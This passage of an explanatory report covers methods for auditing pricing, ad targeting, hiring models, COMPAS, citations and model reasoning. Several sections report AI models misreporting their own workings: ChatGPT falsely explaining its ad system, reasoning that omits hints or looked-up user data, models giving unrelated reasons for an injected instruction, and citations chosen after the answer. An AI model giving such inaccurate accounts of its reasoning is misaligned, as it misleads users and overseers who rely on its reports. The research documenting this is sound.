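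Nearly all the shoppers at a Target store in Saint Paul fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for every item. The cheapest basket cost $81.24 and the most expensive $86.78. The grouping fits Instacart's explanation that shoppers were assigned at random, but sorting them by their data could also have produced it.

The researchers looked for signs of sorting by comparing prices across age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful, which is some evidence against a strong link with those traits. But the traits were not randomly assigned, and the researchers had no shopping histories for the three Safeway sessions, so the comparison could not establish what caused the variation. Instacart's denial also has limits, because the company said brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide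 on discounts.

Simulated accounts let researchers choose the users' traits. In *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026, Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 accounts to represent users of different incomes and races. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the researchers ran more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. Accounts representing lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds of receiving one were multiplied by 0.98 for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If that rate held across the range, an account with an income $50,000 higher would have had about 36 percent of the odds (0.98⁵⁰). The researchers found no significant effect of race, but they cautioned that their sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

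OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the information used to select advertisements: the current conversation, general location, language and advertisers' targeting choices. For users who have personalisation switched on, it adds past chats, memory and earlier interactions with advertisements. It does not list income, but the income result could still be consistent with this list because the researchers built their accounts around the characteristics of neighbourhoods. If the accounts' apparent locations differed, OpenAI could have produced the pattern from location alone, or advertisers could have produced it by choosing certain areas. Communicate Online also mentions differences in what the accounts talked about, which are another possible explanation. A test that varied the signs of income while holding location and conversation fixed would help to separate these explanations.

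OpenAI's other rules also complicate the test. The company doesn't show advertisements near sensitive topics such as health or politics, or to anyone it believes is under 18. It estimates age partly from when and how people use their accounts, so it might mistake some simulated adults for children and show them no advertisements. The researchers assigned incomes to accounts, so the sample size for the income comparison is 91, however many conversations each account held.

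Browser assistants allow a more direct test, because an auditor can reveal a fact and then ask about it. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) tested ten assistants that run as Chrome extensions. They invented a rich man from southern California, born in the 1980s, who liked equestrian sports. In one condition, they typed statements about him into Google or the assistant's chat. In two others, they visited ten revealing web pages, and in one of these they also asked the assistant to summarise the pages. They then asked yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?" and requested holiday ideas, counting any suggestion involving horses as personalisation. In a control condition, they asked the same questions without revealing anything first.

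In the control, two assistants, Sider and Monica, answered that the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports, though nobody had told them so, and they suggested activities with horses. Vekaria and colleagues think the assistants may have picked up these facts from the questions. Both assistants gave the same answers after the researchers had browsed the revealing pages, so those answers are no evidence that they used the pages. After the typed statements, they also answered yes about location, gender and wealth, which they had not done in the control, and this is much better evidence that they used the statements.

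ChatGPT for Google and Copilot gave the clearest results. When the researchers asked about each fact separately, both answered no to every question in the control and yes to every question after the typed statements. Both still recalled all five facts in a new browser tab. Harpa recalled all five in the same tab but none in a new one, which suggests that it relied on the current conversation and had no lasting profile. Harpa also answered no to every question after the browsing, although in another part of the study it had collected the full contents of pages on all 20 websites tested.

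Vekaria and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the majority answer. With three treated runs and three control runs, a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/20, even if all the treated runs gave one answer and all the control runs gave the other. This limit matters less where all five answers changed together than where only one did. The reported answers also had some noise. In a new tab, ChatGPT for Google and Merlin each answered yes to one question in the control. Some assistants also required a Google account, which the researchers had to reuse. They deleted its history between experiments but couldn't be sure that the history was also deleted from the assistants' own servers.

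### What a null result rules out

Before interpreting a null result, in which the test finds no significant effect, an auditor needs to know how much the outputs vary when nothing has changed. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, used two accounts with the same name, age and behaviour for each condition. Any difference between these matched accounts is noise, and an effect of the same size between conditions could easily be noise too.

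The amount of noise determines the test's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose fares vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of σ dollars, and the auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of δ dollars at the two-sided 5 percent level. Each group then needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (2.8 σ/δ)²

accounts. With a standard deviation of $10, detecting a one-dollar effect takes 1,568 accounts in each group. Ten accounts in each group would reliably reveal only an effect of about $12.50. If the auditor could reduce the standard deviation to $2, for example by requesting all the fares for the same flight at the same moment, 63 accounts in each group would be enough.

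A finding of "no significant difference" does not by itself support a claim that the effect is below one dollar. The auditor also has to report a confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. An interval from −$6 to $7 leaves the claim undecided, while one from −$0.40 to $0.70 supports it. Even the narrower interval describes only the average effect, so a few customers could still pay much more, or opposite effects in two groups could cancel out.

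A null result also applies only to the conditions the auditor tried. Tschantz and colleagues found no effects on the Fox News website before they found some on the Times of India website, though both carried Google's advertisements. In another experiment, they had one browser visit websites popular with women and another visit websites popular with men. Google took more than 30 hours to list a gender for either browser, so an auditor who had stopped after a day would have found nothing. An operator may also recognise test accounts and treat them differently, so auditors need separate precautions against that.

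The system may also change during the test. If an auditor collected all the treated fares before an update and all the control fares after it, the update could look like an effect of purchase history. Running both groups at the same time, with random assignment, prevents that mistake, but the result might combine two versions of the system and describe neither accurately. Version numbers don't always reveal an update. Vekaria and colleagues recorded the version of each browser extension, but nine of the ten assistants produced their answers through company servers, where the company could change the model without updating the extension.

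Advertising in ChatGPT has been changing since OpenAI began testing it on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) first described matching ads to the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. By late March the company was reporting continuing improvements in relevance, and its current help page adds location, language and advertisers' targeting choices. Some of these may be fuller descriptions of what it was already doing. The change at Instacart is clearer, because the company told Groundwork Collaborative that its price tests at Target had ended. Repeating the Target sessions today might turn up a single price for each item, but that would not show how Instacart set prices in September 2025.

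## Testing whether other inputs stand in for a barred one

A model can ignore a barred input and still act on the same information. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders left race out of housing loan decisions but used the applicant's postcode. In a segregated city, the postcode largely reveals the applicant's race. An auditor who changed only the race on an application would have seen no effect on the decision.

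Purchases can also stand in for a sensitive fact. In 2012 Target drew criticism for using shopping histories to predict which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. Target made that prediction deliberately, but a model can learn to make a similar one as an intermediate step without anyone intending or labeling it.

### A definition of proxy use

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use in terms of a program's intermediate results. An intermediate result is anything one part of the program computes and passes to the rest, such as whether a customer has bought prenatal vitamins. The program uses a proxy for a protected fact if one of these results is strongly associated with the fact and causally influences the output.

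Few proxies are perfect, and some have too little influence to matter, so the quantitative version sets a threshold for each property. The association between an intermediate result *X* and a protected fact *Z* is

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*).

Here *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the average uncertainty about *X*, in bits, that remains after learning *Z*, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 0 if *X* and *Z* are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the share of random replacements of *X* that change the output, as in Quantitative Input Influence. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

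Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, 500 of whom have children, and its software computes a "likely parent" flag that is right for 495 people in each group. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.08 bits in each direction and the joint uncertainty is 1.08 bits, so the association is 1 − 0.16/1.08, or 0.85. Whether the shop has proxy use of parenthood depends on how it sets prices:

| How the software sets the price | Intermediate result | Association with parenthood | Influence on the price | Proxy use? |
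|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the flag but charges everyone the same | Likely parent | 0.85 | 0 | No |
| Charges more if the account number is odd | Odd account number | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Charges more if the flag is on | Likely parent | 0.85 | 0.5 | Yes |

(The account numbers are unrelated to parenthood and half of them are odd. Influence can't exceed 0.5 in this example because a randomly chosen customer has the same value half the time.)

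Even a fairly accurate flag scores low on the association scale. A flag that was right for 90 percent of each group would score only 0.36, and one that was right for 75 percent would score 0.10.

To find proxies, Datta and colleagues compute both quantities for each part of a program. In one test they trained a decision tree, a model made of successive yes-or-no questions, to predict income from about 48,000 census records. They withheld marital status, but the tree used a strong proxy for it, the relationship status field. When they removed that field too and retrained the tree, it used a new proxy that combined age, sex and capital losses, and both quantities exceeded 0.1 for this proxy. An operator who deletes a sensitive field, and even its most obvious stand-in, therefore can't assume that the model has stopped using the information.

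This method requires the full program and a representative dataset that includes the protected fact. It works on decision trees, linear models and similar systems, but large neural networks have too many parts for it. It can also miss several weak proxies that together have a large effect. Datta and colleagues assume that the operator cooperates, and they note that an operator could hide a proxy from tests that only compare outcomes between groups.

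### Estimating indirect influence from queries

Adler and colleagues developed an audit that doesn't require the model's internals. To test for the influence of race, for example, an auditor would follow these steps:

1. Collect records of real cases that include each person's race, and run them through the model.
2. Alter the other inputs so that they no longer reveal race. Suppose the middle income is $50,000 in one group and $30,000 in the other. The person in the middle of either group is given $40,000, and people at every other rank get the halfway value for that rank. The order within each group stays the same.
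3. Run the altered records through the same model, without retraining it.
4. Measure how far the model's accuracy falls. The fall is the estimated influence of race, including any influence through other inputs.

The auditor can also alter the data in stages and track how the model's accuracy declines, or measure consistency, the share of its original answers that stay the same. Consistency seems better for testing a claim about data use, because there is no correct fare to compare the model's answer with.

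The audit can reveal effects that tests of a single input miss. Adler and colleagues applied it to a decision tree that predicted income from census records. Race and sex had virtually no effect on the tree's predictions when tested with an older method, which scrambles one input at a time. But when the researchers altered the other inputs to conceal race, 8 percent of the predictions changed, and 13 percent changed when they did the same for sex.

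A high score means that the model relies on information that overlaps with the audited fact. It doesn't show which inputs supplied that information, or that the model used race or sex specifically. In another experiment, the researchers trained a decision tree that used only one number, *A*. The data also contained *B*, which was always twice *A*. Concealing *B* changed nearly as many predictions as concealing *A*, although the tree never used *B*.

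The method can also understate the influence of race, because it alters inputs one at a time and combinations of them might still reveal race.

| Method | Access to the model | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the barred input alone | Queries | None beyond the test cases | Whether the model responds to that input directly |
| Indirect-influence audit (Adler and colleagues) | Queries with altered records | Records that include the protected fact | How much the outputs depend on information that overlaps with it |
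| Proxy-use detection (Datta and colleagues) | The full program | Records that include the protected fact | Which calculation acts as the proxy, and how strongly |

An auditor who can send queries still can't always run the indirect-influence audit. An airline customer, for example, can choose dates and destinations but can't submit an invented income or purchase history for a thousand people. The protected fact may also be missing from the records. A shop rarely records who is pregnant, so an auditor might have to infer pregnancy to check whether the shop's model infers it too.

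### What the COMPAS score depends on

Researchers studying COMPAS, the reoffending score discussed earlier, had neither the program nor a way to query it, so they worked from scores that defendants had already received. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), published a formula for the violence score that has no term for race. The formula combines age and age at first arrest with scores for past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. The dispute is over whether race affects the result through inputs like these.

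For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's journalists obtained records from Broward County, Florida, and analysed them with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. Among 6,172 defendants, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score, after adjusting for sex, age band, prior offences, seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. For the violence score, the figure was 77 percent.

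Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica got the effect of age wrong. According to Northpointe's guide, the score is a sum in which only the two age terms can lower the total. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no prior record and nothing else that raises the score. Plotting these lowest scores against age should show the effect of age alone, and the points would form a straight line if the published formula were complete.

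The violence score fell with age by about 0.205 points a year until age 22, by 0.070 a year until about 35, and more slowly after that. By this estimate, an 18-year-old scores about 0.9 points higher than a 24-year-old because of age alone. ProPublica put everyone under 25 in one band. Because age and race are correlated in these records, its regression could have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

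Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without race. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. For the general score, it reduced a linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562, and three more flexible models gave similar results. They concluded that, given age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

That conclusion is less secure than their criticism of ProPublica. An average gap of about 0.2 points between two racial groups of equal size could account for a reduction in error from 0.573 to 0.562. That gap is roughly the effect of four years of age on a young defendant's general score. The records contained none of the 22 questions about work, education and drug use, so Rudin and colleagues had to assume that at most ages somebody in the data had the lowest possible score on those questions too.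 Their conclusion also leaves out any effect of race through criminal history, which matters if arrest records partly reflect how police treat different groups.

The records also contain errors. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that about 4 percent matched a person to the wrong criminal record. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a mistake in how ProPublica built its datasets on reoffending within two years.

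Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias. The company also replied to the reconstruction, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote that reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. It said the formula was an informal description for practitioners and that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables and logic. Rudin and colleagues answered that the "informal description" was an equation, and that defendants don't get the same access. They accepted a correction about counting arrests instead of charges, and when they redid that part of the analysis, the link between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer.

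Neither analysis establishes whether COMPAS uses a proxy for race, because many different formulas could have produced similar scores for these defendants. Someone able to run the software could settle the question about age much more easily by entering the same answers with different dates of birth.

### Résumés without names

Employers now use language models to screen job applications, often after removing names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how often models would call back black and white applicants, using 24,024 pairs of résumés per model. A test based on names shows how a model responds to an obvious signal of race, but not what happens once the employer removes the names.

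*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer ethnicity and gender from other details in a résumé. The researchers wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions by varying languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest four ethnicities and two genders. The models identified both traits with high accuracy and favoured résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender.

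This is evidence of both association and influence, because the outcomes changed when the researchers changed the markers. But it doesn't show that the models inferred ethnicity and then acted on it. For example, a model might treat Mandarin as a useful skill for a job in Singapore. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor could compare jobs where the language is useful with jobs where it isn't, or look for the inference inside the model.

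*Beyond the Name* (2026) questions how far such results depend on the test's design. It notes that Tan and colleagues removed clues in a fixed order, with languages last, and so never tested the other clues in isolation. In its own tests of nine models on 620 résumés, the models reached the maximum score of 1.000 for identifying background when clues were prominent, and differed meaningfully only when clues were faint. An auditor who used only obvious clues could wrongly conclude that all the models were equally sensitive.

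In some languages, grammar can reveal an applicant's gender. German job titles usually have masculine and feminine forms, so deleting the name from a résumé may not conceal it. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tested whether models could recover demographic information from German résumés written by other language models. A successful recovery shows that the information is available, but not that a hiring model uses it.

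### The objection that everything correlates

Almost every useful input correlates with some protected trait, so a ban on all correlated inputs would rule out most models. Datta and colleagues accept this, so their definition of a stand-in requires the association to hold in both directions. Suppose a country has 10,000 postcodes of equal size, and everyone in each postcode belongs to the same one of two equally large groups. A person's postcode determines their group, but knowing the group only halves the number of possible postcodes, so the association is only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model sorts the postcodes into two lists that match the groups, the result has an association of 1 with the group. The definition therefore covers the calculation that isolates the protected trait, and only if that calculation influences the model's output.

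Some proxies that meet both thresholds are still reasonable to use. Datta and colleagues built a model to identify students whose grades were likely to suffer, and found that short study time was a proxy for alcohol use. They considered this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They were more concerned about a model for advertising contraceptives in Indonesia, in which low education was a proxy for religion. Auditors can't distinguish these cases using the two numbers alone, so the method relies on people with legal and ethical expertise to decide which proxies are acceptable.

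*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same researchers, explains that American discrimination law similarly allows a business necessity to excuse an input that produces unequal outcomes. The size of the input's influence matters, because a reason that justifies a small adjustment may not justify basing nearly the whole decision on a proxy.

An auditor checking a factual claim still has to report a proxy that seems justified. If a school said its model used no information about drinking, the study-time rule would count against that claim, even if everyone agreed the school should keep the rule.

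## Checking the system's own explanations and citations

TikTok gives users reasons for the videos it recommends. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked these reasons with automated accounts whose full activity they knew. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to that account. Some other reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation and would fit almost any user.

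The false reason doesn't reveal what TikTok used. The recommendations might have depended on how long the account watched similar videos, for example, while separate software wrote the explanation. Solarova and colleagues warn that auditors who rely on such explanations risk "circular validation", because the information comes from the system they are auditing. The 34 percent figure may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated experiments on personalisation after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly.

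Chatbots can be wrong about their own operators too. When OpenAI began testing ads, a reporter asked ChatGPT why none had appeared. According to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, ChatGPT replied that ads ran only on mobile devices and drew a chart. OpenAI said the reply was entirely untrue. A model can write fluently about an advertising system without any information about how it works, so an auditor has to test its account like any other claim.

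### Scores for each input

Some explanations are numerical. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes feature attribution as giving each input a score for its importance to a prediction. Two widely used methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one case, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses Shapley values to divide the difference between one output and the average output among the inputs. If the average fare is $200 and one customer's fare is $240, SHAP might attribute $25 of the difference to late booking, $10 to a Sunday departure and $5 to purchase history.

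These scores help an auditor decide what to test first. If a fare engine has 50 inputs, a $5 score for purchase history would be a good reason to run a counterfactual test on that input. A score of zero is less informative because it describes only one customer. Auditors who can set the inputs can calculate the scores independently. Others have to trust the operator's figures, and operators can make such explanations misleading.

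Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates the reduction for an auditor checking whether a model responds to one particular input. Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of cases that differ only in that input and look for a pair with different decisions. If 1 percent of all possible pairs would show a difference, about 300 pairs are usually enough to find one, as in the earlier example with customers.

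A single query can show that a model ignores a data field, if the system gives the right kind of explanation. Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their income and adding their savings, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who reaches 100. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 scores 90 and is rejected. The auditor asks for a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest case that would get the opposite decision, and receives an applicant with an income of 44, savings of 12 and the same age. If age had any weight in the formula, the closest approved applicant would have had a different age. The auditor can therefore conclude that the lender ignores age for every applicant, which testing random pairs of applicants could never prove.

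This works only if the model is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and if the operator answers truthfully. It also can't rule out a proxy for age. Other explanations save less in the worst case:

| Explanation | Type of model | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Roughly (1/ε) × log(1/δ) pairs, where ε is the share of pairs that differ and δ is the accepted chance of missing them all |
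| Closest case with the opposite decision | Linear classifier | 1 |
| A range of cases that all get the same decision (an "anchor") | Linear classifier | About as many as learning the model without explanations |
| The path followed through the tree | Decision tree | Proportional to the number of nodes in the tree |

Results were better on average in experiments on standard datasets, where Yadav and colleagues found that typical anchors significantly reduced the number of queries and that auditing decision trees took considerably fewer queries than the trees had nodes. These savings may not carry over to a modern fare engine or language model, which is unlikely to be a linear classifier or a single decision tree.

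### Citations the answer did not depend on

Language models that fetch documents often cite them. A reader can check whether a cited document supports the answer, but this doesn't establish that the model used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model's answer states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that supports this. If the model learned the fact in training and then searched for a page that supports it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though it looks the same as a faithful one.

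Wallat and colleagues looked for unfaithful citations by adding short phrases from a model's answers to other documents and asking the questions again. The model, Cohere's Command R+, cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document was random, and in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited. The phrases were often just a name, such as "Emperor penguin", so the added text gave the model no good reason to cite the document.

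In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with better controls. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

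The citation moved like this for 9 to 15 percent of statements on three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set that used other web pages. Three models trained further to give correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. This is unsurprising because their training rewarded correct answers regardless of what they cited.

The controls matter because a model may cite an altered document for reasons unrelated to the added phrase. When the researchers altered documents that the model already cited for another statement, it cited them again 79 to 90 percent of the time. That rate is weaker evidence of unfaithful citation than it seems, because the model had cited all of these documents before the change.

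Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge another possible explanation for their main result. With the added words, the cartoon summary contains the statement, so a model told to answer from the documents could reasonably cite it. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applied. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

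Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where the answer came from. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the fetched passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false version, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had relied on what it learned in training.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Answers that came from training | Of these, how many had a citation |
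|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a passage about as often when the answer came from their training as when it came from the passages. All six models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the models behind today's leading chatbots.

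The percentages also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 4.6 percent of answers came from training when the date moved by two to five years, and 16.3 percent when it moved by 120 to 200. The model may have rejected dates that looked absurd. In about a quarter of the largest Qwen model's records, the answer included the false date, the date the model had learned and a warning that the source seemed wrong. An earlier version of the test left the passages' titles unaltered, which roughly doubled the measured rates, so an auditor who changes a fact has to change every copy the model can see.

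Abbas and colleagues also tried software that judges whether a passage supports a statement. It did no better than chance at identifying the answers that came from training. The researchers argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from training picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument is good for ordinary use but fits this experiment poorly. They had removed the original date from every passage, so a model that still gave that date was citing a passage that contradicted it, and a reliable checker should have detected the contradiction. The result may partly reflect software that is bad at comparing dates.

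### Removing passages and measuring the answer's probability

Context attribution estimates how much each passage contributed to an answer. The simplest version is an ablation. It removes one passage and measures how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same answer:

score of passage *i* = log *P*(answer | all passages) − log *P*(answer | all passages except *i*).

If removing a passage cuts the probability from 0.80 to 0.20, the passage's score is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability falls only to 0.79, the score is about 0.01.

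Like other tests that remove one input at a time, this version misses duplicates, so two passages containing the same fact can both score zero. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes many random sets of passages and fits a simple formula that predicts the answer's probability from which passages remain. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of repeated evidence in long documents, ran ContextCite with 64 and 128 random removals per answer, keeping each block of text half the time. Suppose the model gives the answer whenever at least one of two duplicate passages is present. The answer then appears every time the first passage is present and half the time when it is absent, so the formula gives each passage about half the credit.

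A relevant passage can still score low if the model already knows the information in it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a page of software documentation that correctly answers a programming question. If the model learned the same fact in training, removing the page changes little, and the page scores about as low as an irrelevant one. They compared how four methods ranked passages before and after training a model on some of the same material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

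Trinh and colleagues treat these changes as errors, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. For an auditor asking whether the model used a page, however, a lower score may be right. If the model would have given the same answer without the page, the answer didn't depend on it. That doesn't mean the page was irrelevant, or that the model had never used the same material in training. Attributing an answer to particular training examples requires different methods.

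Abbas and colleagues tested whether such scores could distinguish answers that came from the passages from those that came from training. Removing one passage at a time gave an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. The best method compared the probability of the disputed word with and without all the passages, and its AUROC averaged 0.79. They consider even this method too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

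All these scores require control over the passages and access to the answer's probability. An ordinary chatbot user usually has neither, but can sometimes edit or delete a stored document and ask again.

### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reliably mentioned everything that influenced the answer, an auditor could just read it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

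*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports those figures and extends the test to 12 models whose weights are public. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint 35.5 percent of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4 percent of the time when it was described as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

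The newer figures don't show that models have become more open since 2025. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 percent of cases, nearly twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the difference. The figures also depend on how the reasoning is scored. For Qwen3.5-27B, one method found acknowledgments in 68.3 percent of cases and another in 98.9 percent.

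An auditor may also be unable to see the model's reasoning. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found that about 87.5 percent of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93 percent of reasoning texts mentioned it and no final answers did. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that the reasoning of closed models is not publicly accessible. A customer of a closed model might therefore see only the final answer.

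Systems seem especially likely to leave data they look up out of their explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each model received signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a lookup. The signs were either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

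They then measured how often an answer followed the preference but the reasoning recorded no decision to follow it. If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning records that decision in 60 percent of those, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. In all 15 models, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for lookups than for user messages. Raw material also raised the rate in most comparisons. The higher rate for lookups matters for claims about personal data, because a stored profile or browsing history usually reaches the model through a lookup.

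Asking for better disclosure did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap in openness between lookups and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

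This measure is stricter than the one in the hint experiments because the reasoning must include a decision to tailor the answer, not just mention the preference. The researchers also counted only cases in which the same model took no firm position when the preference was absent, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that the preference caused the answer.

Asking the model to explain its answer afterwards can be unreliable too. Hao and colleagues inserted an instruction into the reasoning of three models, for example to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists, and then asked why he was missing. When the inserted reason was mild, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in 35.3 percent of replies, Qwen3-235B in 70.9 percent and Qwen3-8B in 14.2 percent. When the reason was a hatred of humans, the figures fell to 5.1, 17.9 and 1.0 percent. When the models didn't disclose the inserted reason,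 they mostly gave unrelated ones, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

Some of these disclosure rates may be too low, because the researchers appear to have asked the follow-up question every time, even when the model had ignored the instruction. When given a mild reason, DeepSeek-R1 still kept the expected item in 43.6 percent of lists. If none of its disclosures came from those cases, it disclosed the reason about 63 percent of the time when the instruction worked (35.3/56.4).

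The written reasoning may also contain steps that aren't needed to reach the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps and checked whether the answer changed. For Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer at most 15 percent of the time on each of six tasks. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed the answer 74 to 88 percent of the time on five of them. An unnecessary step isn't always false, since another step may contain the same information. But a mention of a customer's profile in a model's reasoning doesn't alone establish that the profile affected the answer.

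In 2026 Anthropic described the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". That description could be true even if the reasoning often omits where information came from. For example, a model might write that it will recommend a cheap hotel, and then do so, without mentioning the stored profile that suggested a low budget.

### Turning a self-report into a test

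A self-report is a useful lead when it names a specific source that the auditor can change. If a shopping assistant's reasoning mentions a customer's past purchases, the auditor can run a counterfactual test on that history. A reason like "popular in your country" is much less useful because it doesn't name a specific source. The auditor still has to test the purchase history if the assistant doesn't mention it or denies using it.

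| Account the auditor receives | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A platform says it recommended a video because of the user's comments | Check whether the account has commented, then compare matched accounts that do and don't comment |
| An operator supplies a score for each input | Calculate the scores independently if possible, then change the inputs in question |
| A chatbot cites a document | Change the fact in every copy the system can fetch, then ask again |
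| A model's reasoning mentions a stored profile | Change or remove the profile and compare repeated answers |

When an auditor can't change the source, they can use records of what the system fetched to confirm that a document or profile reached the model, but not that the answer depended on it.

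## Testing whether a dataset was in the training data

An auditor can edit a stored profile and ask a chatbot the same question again to see whether the answer changes, but cannot remove a newspaper's archive from a model already trained on it. A model trained without the archive is rarely available for comparison, so auditors look for traces of training in the model's behaviour. Using these traces to judge whether a particular item was in the training data is called membership inference. Researchers call items in the training data members and all other items non-members.

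The method began in privacy research. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) examined classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between records that were in its training data and records that were not. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where knowing that someone's record was in the training data is enough to reveal that they were a patient.

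### Scoring a text by how well the model predicts it

A language model gives a probability to each token, which is a word or part of a word, based on the tokens before it. Training raises these probabilities for the texts in the training data. The simplest test therefore averages them over a text *x* of *T* tokens:

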